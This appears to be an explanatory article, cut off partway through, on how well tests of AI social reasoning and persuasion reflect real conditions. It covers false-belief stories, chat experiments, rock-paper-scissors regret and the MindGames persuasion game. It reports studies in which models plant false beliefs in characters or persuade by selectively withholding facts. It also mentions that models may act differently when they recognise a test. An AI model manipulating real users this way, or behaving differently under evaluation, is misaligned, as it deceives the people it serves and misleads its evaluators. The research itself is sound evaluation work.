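# Ecological validity in tests of AI social reasoning and persuasion

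## What ecological validity means and how AI social skills are tested

Ecological validity is how closely the conditions and behaviour in a test match those in the situation the tester wants the result to describe. Psychologists have argued about the idea since the 1940s, mostly over whether laboratory findings on perception, memory and child development hold outside the laboratory. The same question now applies to tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers test these models' ability to work out what people know, want and intend (social reasoning) and to change what people believe or choose (persuasion). Two invented examples show how much such tests can differ.

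In one test, a model reads a short story in which Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is out, Tom moves the keys to a coat pocket. The question is whether Maya will look first in the drawer, the coat pocket or the kitchen table. The correct answer is the drawer.

In the other, a model chats with a resident for ten minutes about whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The researchers have told the model to raise her support for the charge, and she rates her support from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. She may dispute a figure, mention that she drives her father to hospital every week, change the subject, or close the window after two minutes.

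The keys story is a fixed-answer test, also called a static benchmark: its material does not react to the model, and the tester scores answers against an answer key. It fixes nearly everything that varies in the chat. Every model reads the same words about the same Maya, so anyone can rerun the test, and no model scores higher because it got an easier Maya. But the model has nothing to find out, because the story supplies all the relevant facts about Maya's mind, and no answer affects what comes next. In the chat, a clumsy second message may get a colder third reply, and the model has to carry on from there.

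Stories like Maya's are called false-belief tasks and come from developmental psychology. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she is away, and a child predicts where Sally will look for it. The task tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. A child who points to the box has given the marble's location and ignored Sally's belief about it. But Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that one can also reach the right answer without reasoning about beliefs, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them.

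Moore and colleagues call such tasks "spectatorial" because the test-taker predicts a scene it has no part in. They contrast this with planning theory of mind, which means using a model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. For example, if you want a friend to go vegan, it would help to know whether they care about animals, worry about the climate or spend a lot of time cooking, and you can ask before choosing an argument.

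Moore and colleagues argue that persuading someone in an open conversation does not necessarily demonstrate that skill, although persuasion looks like a natural test of it. A persuader tries to change a target's belief or choice, and researchers usually measure the target's belief before and after the exchange. They say the persuader can succeed with memorised arguments, rhetorical technique, or facts the target had not heard, none of which requires any understanding of the particular person.

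### Four kinds of validity

Internal validity is how confident we can be that the factor the experimenter varied caused the result. The keys story has high internal validity because researchers can write a second version in which Maya watches Tom through the doorway and keep every other word the same. If a model answers "drawer" to the original and "coat pocket" to the new version, the change in what Maya saw explains the difference. The chat, as described so far, has low internal validity. Average support might rise from 50 to 57 because the model argued well, or because spending ten minutes thinking about traffic makes anyone more supportive of the charge. To separate the two explanations, the researchers need a randomly chosen comparison group that spends the same ten minutes with the same model on an unrelated topic.

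Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. The keys story can lack construct validity even with its two versions, because the last-saw-it rule gives the right answer to both. The chat with a comparison group has good construct validity as a test of persuasion, but the same procedure would have less as a test of theory of mind, for the reasons Moore and colleagues give.

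External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, tasks and times. A chat experiment about one road charge, with paid volunteers from one country, can have excellent internal validity and still be weak evidence for claims about pensions or vaccines.

External and ecological validity are different, though many psychologists confuse them. A highly artificial test can produce a result that holds almost everywhere. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, give the example of an 1897 experiment in which people learned nonsense syllables. Twenty-four repetitions spread over twelve days led to three times the recall of the same number packed into three days. Later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice with spelling lists in classrooms and with post office workers learning to type postcodes.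 A natural test can also produce a result that doesn't generalize. Some memory researchers asked people to remember to make a phone call or post a card on a set date in their daily lives, but could not control whether they used written reminders, or remembered and did not bother.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis treat resemblance and generalizability as two parts of ecological validity, give more weight to generalizability, and conclude that the term then hardly differs from external validity. Keeping the two parts separate is more useful for someone designing an AI test, who can judge resemblance before running it but has to wait until the result is tried elsewhere to see whether it generalizes. Clinical psychologists make a similar distinction. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of testing in schizophrenia, uses "verisimilitude"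 for how closely a test's mental demands resemble those of everyday life, and treats it as a matter of judgement. Whether scores predict how patients behave at home is a separate, empirical question.

### Brunswik's cues and Bronfenbrenner's settings

The term originally had a much narrower meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who trained in Vienna and later worked at Berkeley, used "ecological validity" for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the world it signals. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, use the example of guessing a stranger's age. Hair colour, skin and posture each correlate with age to some degree, and the strength of that correlation is the cue's ecological validity. A low value in this sense describes the environment and does not imply a flaw in an experiment.

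Brunswik worried that experimenters distort these links. In the rat mazes of his day, food might always be behind the black door, a perfect correlation that animals seldom meet outside a laboratory. The keys story contains a similar correlation. A character who misses the move always holds a false belief, whereas real people hear about things from others, guess, or notice keys jingling in the coat.

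His remedy was representative design, which means defining the environment of interest and then sampling situations from it as pollsters sample voters. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes a demonstration in which an experimenter stopped a student in 174 situations during her daily routine and had her estimate the size of the object she was looking at. He analysed the 93 cases in which the object lay at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99. The size of the image on her retina correlated with true size at only 0.70, and at 0.14 once he left out objects smaller than ten centimetres. She was evidently correcting well for distance in everyday conditions.

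The largest extent was about 100,000 times the smallest, and Brunswik noted that over such a range a correlation can be near perfect despite occasional errors of 200 to 300 per cent. The study sampled many different situations, but it had only one subject, plus the experimenter, who made similar estimates as a check.

Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes a double standard in most of psychology, where researchers chose their participants with care and then generalized to situations they had never sampled. For example, studies of how accurately people judge one another might use several hundred judges but only one person to be judged. Hammond's rule is that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled, which is a serious constraint on AI evaluation. A persuasion study that tests 5,000 participants on one policy has sampled only one policy.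 A benchmark with a thousand items built from a single story template has nearly the same problem.

According to Hammond, experimental psychologists raised two objections. The first was that they didn't see how anyone could sample situations. Hammond answers that a researcher must use some theory to specify which features of a situation matter, much as a pollster chooses age and gender before drawing a sample. The second was that experimenters don't want to generalize beyond the laboratory and only want to test a hypothesis under the conditions it requires. Hammond thought the two sides had reached an impasse on this point. The second objection seems fair for a study of mechanism, but it doesn't justify publishing a model's score as a sign of how the model will deal with its users.

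By the 1970s, many psychologists were using "ecological validity" to mean how closely an experiment resembles everyday life. Hammond considered this a corruption of the term. The psychologist Kihlstrom, however, considers both uses legitimate because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment, according to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*.

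Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, gave the most careful version of the broader use. In *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development* (1977), he complained that much of his field had become "the science of the strange behavior of children in strange situations". But he did not consider a study valid merely because it took place in a natural setting. He defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment, as the subject experiences it, has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By this definition, a laboratory suits a study of how a small child reacts to an unfamiliar place, but it is a poor guide to family life. Infants smiled at and reached for their fathers more than their mothers at home, but favored their mothers in the laboratory.

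The words "as the subject experiences it" matter for AI because two participants may read identical messages and still be in different environments, if one thinks she is chatting with another volunteer and the other knows that a program is trying to change her mind. Bronfenbrenner also held that researchers who treat laboratory behaviour as representative of behaviour elsewhere must show an empirical relation between the two.

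### Validity for a named situation

A test cannot resemble "the real world" in general, because nobody has defined what that is. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace this complaint to a dispute in 1899. Wesley Mills objected that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying specifically what was wrong with them. In a modern study of where people look when they are with others, pairs of volunteers baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers said they could not generalize to "any given real-world interaction", as if such interactions formed one category. Holleman and colleagues prefer to speak of cake-baking attention, waiting-room attention and garage-sale attention, and to find out what these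 have in common.

Without that sort of detail, the term only expresses approval or disapproval of a study. The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) warns against using it as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. It recommends assessing a study's setting, stimuli and measured responses separately.

An AI evaluation is therefore ecologically valid only for a named situation. For the road-charge chat, that situation might be a resident who opens a chatbot on her phone to ask about the charge, does not know that its operator has told it to favour the scheme, and can leave whenever she likes. The experiment's stimuli match this well, since in both cases a model replies to a person's messages. The setting matches less well if the researchers recruited participants, paid them and told them that they were in a study. The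 response may match worst, because a rating on a slider is quite different from a vote. If the situation were instead a campaigner speaking to the resident on her doorstep, the stimuli would not match either.

The keys story resembles neither of these. But it would be close to the job if a hospital wanted a model to read written incident reports and mark which nurses knew that a doctor had changed a dose, because that task also involves reading a short text with nobody to talk to. Whether a fixed-answer format is a defect therefore depends on the claim that the score has to support. For claims about influence on the public, even an experiment that closely matches real conditions is weaker evidence than measurements from ordinary use.

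### How studies express an effect

Persuasion studies report results in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. Suppose 1,000 people take part in the road-charge experiment. Half chat with the model about the charge and half about gardening. Afterwards, average support for the charge is 57 in the first group and 51 in the second.

The chat raised support by 6 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with the gardening group. If both groups started at 50, support rose by 7 points among people who discussed the charge and by 1 point in the gardening group, which heard no argument about it.

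Percentage points describe a difference between two shares. If the researchers count everyone above 50 as a supporter, and find 310 supporters among the 500 who discussed the charge and 260 among the 500 in the gardening group, the shares are 62% and 52%, an effect of 10 percentage points. The same difference can be reported as a 19% increase relative to the gardening group, which sounds bigger. Either figure depends heavily on where people begin. Someone who moves from 48 to 54 counts as a new supporter, but someone who moves from 20 to 45 does not, despite changing far more.

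A standard deviation (SD) effect is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. This lets readers compare a study that used a 0–100 slider with one that used a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation here is 24, the difference of 6 points is an effect of 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 SD. If answers also follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person from the road-charge chats would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the gardening chats about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

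An effect's size in SDs also depends on the standard deviation used as the divisor. In a sample of people who mostly agree with one another, the standard deviation might be 12, and the same 6 points would become 0.5 SD. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings, which is often smaller than that of the ratings themselves and so also makes the effect look larger. An SD figure is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the raw difference and the standard deviation it used.

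## Deciding whether a fixed-answer test is enough

A fixed-answer test can show that a model is able to do something, such as work out where Maya thinks her keys are, but not that the model changes anyone's mind, because the test includes no one to persuade. Whether the test is enough depends on which of three claims the evaluator wants to make.

A claim about capacity is a claim that the model can infer what someone believes, wants or will do next. Stories with an answer key can support such a claim if the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts like the last-saw-it rule. A pass then shows that the model can make the inference with material of that kind. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since a model may have the ability but fail because of the wording or the answer format.

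A claim about conversation is that people who talk to the model end up with different beliefs, or make different choices, because of what it wrote. Testing such a claim requires real people, a randomly assigned comparison group and a measurement of beliefs or choices afterwards, as in the road-charge experiment. Language models prompted to play the human side can help with piloting, but how closely they match people is a separate problem.

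A claim that a model changes people in ordinary use is about people who come to it for their own reasons and stay as long as they like. An experiment in which paid recruits talk with the model gives only partial evidence for this claim. Testing it requires evidence from the service itself, preferably with some feature of the model varied at random among users.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a model may persuade people by reciting good arguments, without inferring anything about its audience. A model may also infer a great deal about its audience and not use what it infers. So a model with a low score on false-belief stories may still be able to influence the public, and a high score is not evidence that a model does.

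### The case for artificial tests

*In defense of external invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, answers the complaint that laboratory experiments are unlike real life. Like Hammond's critics, Mook argues that many experimenters never meant to predict what happens outside the laboratory. They may be testing a theory that predicts what should happen inside it, or asking whether something can happen, however rarely it does. An effect is more impressive when it appears under conditions that should suppress it, and some useful conditions don't exist outside the laboratory.

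All of this applies to the keys story. If a model tracks beliefs, it should change its answer when Maya watches Tom through the doorway, and that prediction is worth testing even if no user ever asks about keys. Unlike a resident, a model can also answer the question a thousand times, with one word changed each time and no memory of earlier attempts.

Fixed-answer tests are also easier to repeat on new models. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice items, asking each one five times with the options in a different order, for a total of over 900,000 answers. The items were expensive to write and check, but anyone can now run them on a new model and compare it directly with the other 22. In a study with human participants, researchers have to recruit again for every new model, and the new group will never exactly match the first.

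Mook's argument covers only researchers who don't generalize beyond the laboratory, and language models add a difficulty he didn't face. When a child passes a false-belief task, psychologists assume that the same understanding guides what she does in the playground. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't assume the same of a language model, which may answer a question about someone correctly and then act in ways that don't fit its answer.

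*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) defended laboratory work a year before Mook did. Much like Bronfenbrenner, it argued that surface realism matters less than the meaning people give to the setting and to their own actions in it. The nearest equivalent for a model is whether it treats an item as an exam question. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test than when it takes the situation as real, and bare, artificial items are probably easier to recognise as tests.

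### Spectators and participants

The opposing case comes from social neuroscience. In *Toward a second-person neuroscience* (2013), Schilbach, Timmermans and colleagues complained that their field had studied how people understand one another almost entirely by having participants lie alone in a scanner and watch or think about others. Such experiments treat social understanding as something one person can do without affecting the other or getting a response.

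They hold that social cognition is fundamentally different when we are emotionally engaged with someone or interacting with them. We can be engaged without interacting, as when we watch a moving film, or interact with little engagement, as when we hastily buy a bus ticket from a cashier. In an interaction, what we do prompts a reaction, which we then have to take in and respond to.

Only part of this transfers to language models. The claim about engagement depends on feelings and bodily responses, which help people tell what state the other person is in. Evidence that people's brains work differently when they are engaged gives no reason to expect the same of a model. The claim about interaction applies even to a system without a body, because any system that takes part in an exchange, unlike one that only watches, has to deal with the consequences of its own moves.

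Even for people, the evidence was thin when Schilbach and colleagues wrote. They called the brain imaging findings preliminary and complained, among other things, that few researchers had studied the question. They also accepted that existing experiments investigated real, though limited, parts of social cognition, and Mook could have agreed with that. The main disagreement is over whether performance as a spectator predicts performance as a participant. Researchers can test this with language models by giving the same model both kinds of task.

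### What a fixed answer takes out

Suppose an evaluator turns the road-charge conversation into a multiple-choice item. A resident who drives her father to hospital every week opposes the charge and worries about the cost. The test-taker must choose the message most likely to change her mind. The options are messages about cleaner air, faster buses, the exemption for hospital visits, and how the city will spend the money. The correct answer is the exemption. The item is reasonable, but it leaves out most of what persuading her would involve.

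The evaluator has already told the model about the resident's father. In the chat, she may not mention him unless the model asks, and the model has to notice that it doesn't know why she objects before it can ask. Models often fail to do this. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, asked people to compare chatbots that supported them with personal problems. Some complained that the models "just jump into solutions" when they should "ask questions like a computer tech would".

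The item also gives the model four arguments to choose from. Recognising the exemption as the best of them is easier than thinking of it, and in the chat the model must decide how to phrase it, when to raise it and what to leave out. On the fixed-answer test, the model can't get credit for a better argument that isn't among the four.

The resident might then reply that her neighbour applied for the exemption and waited four months. A good persuader would stop recommending the exemption or find out whether there is a faster route. The evaluator could write a second item that includes her reply, but the model would then be continuing a conversation that someone else had steered, and would never have to recover from its own mistakes.

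She might also misunderstand the model. If it writes that the charge "stops at six" and she replies that she never leaves home that early, she has taken "six" to mean six in the morning, and the model has to infer this from her odd reply. In the keys story, the narrator makes clear who has missed what, and the false belief is never about the test-taker's own words.

Finally, the resident can argue back. If she disputes a figure, the model has to defend it, check it, or concede the point and gain some trust. An evaluator can write an objection into a test item but can't know which objection she would raise, or whether she would raise it again after hearing the answer.

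A model could be good at some of these things and bad at others, and a single score from a full conversation would not show which. That is one reason to add them back one at a time.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues isolate the third of these omissions, adapting to what the other party does. They call predicting another agent's behaviour "literal theory of mind" and responding well to it "functional theory of mind". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss this difference as the "literal–functional gap" in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

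Both have formal definitions. For an interaction of T steps, the literal measure is a loss:

L = D( φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T) )

Here a₁ to a_T are the partner's actual actions and â₁ to â_T are the model's predictions. The function φ translates actions into whatever the tester cares about, such as goals or beliefs, and D measures the distance between the truth and the prediction. In the experiments φ leaves the actions as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional measure is a regret:

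Δ = Σₜ (bₜ − rₜ)

In this formula, rₜ is the reward the model earns at step t, and bₜ is the reward it would have earned with the best possible response to this partner. The second formula does not include predictions, so a model could predict its partner perfectly and still have a large regret.

This happened in rock, paper, scissors, where each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant rock, always playing paper earns 1 point a round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret, the shortfall from the best reply, is 1 per round. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted its opponent's move correctly 97% of the time but had a regret of 0.97. Acting on its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05.

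Prompting helped only partly. The newer Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when Riemer and colleagues told it what its opponent was about to play. A simple learning program that started with no information about the rules or the opponent had a regret of 0.08.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in a 32-billion-parameter version, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret against the constant opponent was only 0.07, although it predicted that opponent's move correctly just 64% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its previous moves. So prediction accuracy and regret need to be measured separately, and success against one opponent doesn't guarantee success against another.

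I would not read these results as proof that fixed-answer tests measure nothing.

The program that beat every Llama model was a table of moves and outcomes, which nobody would say has a theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this and define the ability by the problem it solves, whatever the mechanism. That definition is sensible for engineering, but it leaves open whether a good functional score has anything to do with understanding others. Their literal scores also depended heavily on how they got predictions from the model. Mixtral, another open model, predicted 97% of moves correctly when they read off its most probable next word, 60% when they asked it a question, and 34%, about the level of guessing, when they told it to reason first.

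They also concede that some jobs require only prediction. If a person will make the decision and wants only the model's prediction about the other side, literal theory of mind is the relevant skill. The hospital with the incident reports is in this position.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made a closer comparison with more recent models. They gave each model a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model pursued the goal by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, so that each character saw only what the plan required. For every goal, the researchers also wrote a question version, with a story in which events had already produced the same beliefs, followed by questions about who believed what. A model passed the question version only if it answered every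 question correctly.

The following shares come from their counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Passed the question version | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 came narrowly last of these four on the questions, but it came first on the actions by more than 30 points and was the only model to outperform the human participants there. An evaluator using only the question scores to choose the model best at planting false beliefs would have picked the wrong one.

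Item-by-item results on the question version of a task also only weakly predict results on the action version. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the question version, it failed the action version 69% of the time, compared with 48% when it had passed the questions. For GPT-5, the figures were 27% and 18%. Slater and colleagues can't explain why GPT-5 differs, but they suggest that developers increasingly train models to act, which may make the action version of a task easier.

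The characters in these tasks go where the model sends them and never speak. The test restores the choice of what to do but leaves out questions, replies and objections. Slater and colleagues defend this as working from the bottom up. An evaluator who starts with a simple task and adds one demand at a time can see which addition causes the trouble, whereas a failure in a realistic conversation might have many causes. However, the early tests in such a series support only narrow claims, and Slater and colleagues say their results don't settle how safe a model would be in use.

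### Whether gains on stories carry over to conversation

Developers who want a model to understand its users better can train or prompt it to do well on theory-of-mind stories. Gong and colleagues tested whether this helps when the model talks to someone.

They begin by writing down the two ways of scoring. In a static test, the model reads a story Sᵢ and a question Qᵢ and picks the option oᵢ that it finds most probable. Its score is the share of picks that match the key cᵢ:

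Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[oᵢ = cᵢ]

N is the number of questions, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

In an interactive test, the model has a task T and the dialogue up to turn t, written here as Dₜ. It infers the person's hidden mental state, zₜ₊₁, and writes its next message in the light of all three. Scoring functions φ₁ to φₘ each rate an aspect of the exchange from 0 to 1, a rule called Agg combines the ratings into one number, and weights wₜ that add up to 1 set how much each turn counts:

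M = E[ Σₜ wₜ · Agg( φ₁(Dₜ, T, zₜ₊₁), …, φₘ(Dₜ, T, zₜ₊₁) ) ]

The E stands for an average over all the dialogues that this model, person and task might produce. Its own messages and the choice of partner therefore both help determine which dialogues the model encounters.

The formula includes the mental state z, but Gong and colleagues measured results: right answers, working code, and the quality of replies. A high M shows that the conversations went well but, like a win at rock, paper, scissors, it doesn't show that the model read the person correctly.

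Gong and colleagues tried four techniques. Foresee and Reflect (FaR) prompts the model to work out what the user needs and anticipate follow-up questions. Perspective-Taking (PT) prompts it to consider what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on worked examples of theory-of-mind stories, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for correct answers about those stories. They tested two models, both old by 2026. They applied all four techniques to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the first three to GPT-4o, a much larger closed model that they could not train with RL.

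No technique reliably improved results on tasks with a definite goal. ChatBench turns exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations with a user who wants the answer. GPT-4o scored 83.18% without any technique, and the best of the seven altered models, GPT-4o with FaR, gained 0.25 points. The worst, Llama with SFT, lost 1.76 points from a base of 71.38%. None of the overall differences was statistically significant. Results were similarly mixed for document editing and programming.

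The data are enough to reject a large, general improvement, but the lack of significance doesn't rule out modest effects. GPT-4o with FaR gained 4.3 points on the moral questions, where one would most expect theory of mind to matter, and the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Results were better for emotional support, where Gong and colleagues used two collections of counselling and support dialogues and rated replies on seven qualities, including listening, empathy and safety. On the first collection, FaR and PT each raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58. On the second, FaR raised it from 7.36 to 7.54. Llama gained up to 0.12 from PT, but training lowered some of its ratings. Its rating for ethical conduct fell by 0.35 and 0.40 points after RL.

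The gains may not come from better mind-reading, because the FaR prompt also tells the model to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy rating by itself. Gong and colleagues compared the prompt with the unaltered model, but not with a prompt that asked only for the tone.

Only a small part of this involved people. For that part, Gong and colleagues recruited 100 participants and assigned half to the GPT-4o versions and half to the Llama versions. Each participant chose one of six problems, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and wrote to all the assigned versions at once over three rounds. In each round, they ranked the anonymous replies from best to worst, and the top reply became part of the conversation for the next round.

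The average ranks barely differed. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), the averages for GPT-4o were 2.43 for PT, 2.48 for FaR, 2.53 for the unaltered model and 2.56 for SFT. Gong and colleagues measured agreement among participants' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.015 for the GPT-4o group and 0.004 for the Llama group, and neither value was distinguishable from chance. They calculated that they would probably have detected a W of 0.10 with groups of this size.

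Low agreement can mean that people can't tell the versions apart, or that they can but want different things. The comments suggest both. Some participants liked a reply that acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, while others found this long-winded and wanted a to-do list.

The procedure also gave a model little chance to show that it could ask a good question in round one and use the answer in round three. The favourite reply always carried the conversation forward, so in the second and third rounds every version was continuing a dialogue that other versions had helped to write, and nobody talked to a single version from beginning to end.

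The study's value as evidence about static tests depends on how much the techniques raised static scores, and mostly they didn't raise them much. On one set of stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to between 51% and 52%. On another, PT lowered both models' scores slightly. A technique that hardly improves performance on stories can't be expected to improve conversation much. The exception is RL, which raised Llama's score from 61% to 81% on the second set. That version scored 0.57 points below the unaltered model on ChatBench, did worse on ethical conduct, and came first in only 11% of participants' rankings, against 19% for the unaltered model. This is only one small model, but it is the study's clearest case of a large gain on stories that did not carry over.

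### Fixed-answer benchmarks in 2026

The older story tasks no longer separate good models. Tong and colleagues' benchmark covers 46 kinds of task, which they took from earlier benchmarks, adapted from psychology or invented. Llama-2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, and the best models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. On the older kinds of item, average accuracy across all 22 models clustered between 90% and 100%. If every candidate gets nearly everything right, the score can't be used to choose between them or to measure further progress.

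The newer tasks were harder, with accuracy below 60% on many items. The weakest area was perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from where somebody else is standing. Median accuracy there was about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so the models must have tended toward particular wrong answers. Fixed-answer tests are good at producing specific, repeatable findings like this.

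GPT-5.1 wrote many of the benchmark's items, and the team revised or discarded any item on which the model's answer differed from the human annotators'. That probably favours GPT-5.1 and models like it. The team also told every model to answer directly, so the scores may understate what a model can do when it has time to reason.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, worry that models have seen so many variants of the marble story in training that they can solve new ones by recognizing their structure. Their alternative is a coordination game in which two models each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. A chef and a florist might see "oven", "bouquet", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, they should both choose "herb", which relates to both professions. If only the chef knows, the chef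 should choose "bouquet", because the florist has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, both should choose "time", the only word that isn't tied to a profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the 13 smaller models made it in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. They tended not to account for what their partner didn't know. When neither player knew anything about the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless prompted to consider the other player's knowledge.

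Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have made the word associations easier for it to guess. The game still has an answer key. Two players who both chose "oven" would have coordinated, but Rocca and colleagues count that as an accident. Adding a second player makes the test harder to memorise, but it still isn't a conversation, because each player moves once and never learns what the other did.

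## A persuasion task run at three levels of control

MindGames is a game in which one player tries to persuade another to choose a particular policy. Moore and colleagues first used a computer program as the target, then people playing an assigned role, and then people deciding for themselves. Each step made the game more like real persuasion but made it harder to tell why a persuader had won. The ranking of the persuaders also changed. When persuaders had to find out what the target knew and wanted, humans easily outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at persuading the program, but did no better than o3 at persuading people.

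### Planning with theory of mind

The game tests planning theory of mind, a concept from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022). They argue that psychologists have treated theory of mind almost entirely as a means of predicting people. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and doesn't know that it has moved from the north car park to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

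To get Harold to the truck, Grace needs to know what causes him to eat where he does. Suppose he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park. The door is then an excellent predictor of where he will eat, but sending him through it won't help, because he will turn north once outside. If Grace tells him to look out of the south window, he will see the truck and change his mind about where it is. Ho and colleagues call this knowledge a causal model, because she can use it to predict what would happen if she intervened.

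Ho and colleagues also describe a way of influencing people that needs no model. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often without knowing why he likes it. They think such habits plausibly account for much of people's day-to-day influence on one another, and that planning is most useful when the goal or the constraints are new. If they are right, much ordinary persuasion may work without theory of mind. A test of planning therefore needs a situation in which stock phrases and familiar arguments fail.

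### The game

The two players discuss three proposals, each of which raises, lowers or has no effect on three attributes. In the AI policy version, the attributes are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. Other versions concern the Moon, ocean energy, education and meat in school lunches. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. The persuader sees all nine effects, while the target starts with only five. The persuader has eight messages, each of up to 300 characters, to win the target over to one proposal.

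In the following invented game, the target likes all three attributes equally, so a proposal earns 1 point for each attribute it raises and loses 1 for each it lowers. The four effects marked with asterisks count as 0 because the target doesn't know about them.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total the target sees at first | Total on all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
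| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target initially prefers C. Disclosing that A raises speed only ties A with C, and the program keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The persuader must therefore also disclose that C lowers safety, which leaves A with 1 point and C with 0, so the target chooses A. If the persuader then mentions B's two benefits, B rises to 2 points and the target switches to B.

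Moore and colleagues used software to generate games with this structure, in which a persuader loses by disclosing nothing, disclosing everything, or praising only the preferred proposal. They also varied what the target likes. In some games the target dislikes safety, speed and trust, so the usual arguments for rapid and popular progress backfire.

The task has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows what the target knows and likes, and the persuader can win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about both, work out which two facts would change the target's choice, and withhold the rest.

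### A target that responds only to facts

In the first experiment, the target was a "naively rational" bot. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each incoming message by whether it stated an effect of a proposal or asked what the bot knew or liked. A script then produced the reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, believed every effect it heard about and always chose the proposal with the most points.

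No other kind of argument could persuade the bot. In one game, o3 told it that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as A's effects on speed and trust, and then did the sums for it. This achieved nothing because the bot gives every effect the same weight. The experiment has high internal validity because a persuader can win only by getting the right facts across and leaving out the wrong ones.

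Some wins will still be luck. Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by disclosing facts at random, with repeats allowed, if either of B's hidden benefits ruined the game. For n disclosures, the probability is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that the harmful ones don't. The best number of disclosures is six, which gives 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. The first experiment used a slightly stricter baseline of 10%, and the other two used 7.5%.

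Beating this baseline doesn't by itself show much planning. In the invented game, a persuader who asked what the bot knew and then disclosed two of the four missing facts at random would win one game in six without asking what the bot liked.

### Replacing the bot with people

o3 played about 200 games against the bot in each condition. The human scores came from an earlier study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, which had compared 124 people with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The people played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games.

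In the second experiment, humans replaced the bot as targets. The researchers told them which attributes to like, showed them the same incomplete facts, and paid them a $1 bonus whenever they chose the best proposal by those preferences. Unlike the bot, they could volunteer what they wanted, ask questions, or simply take the persuader's advice.

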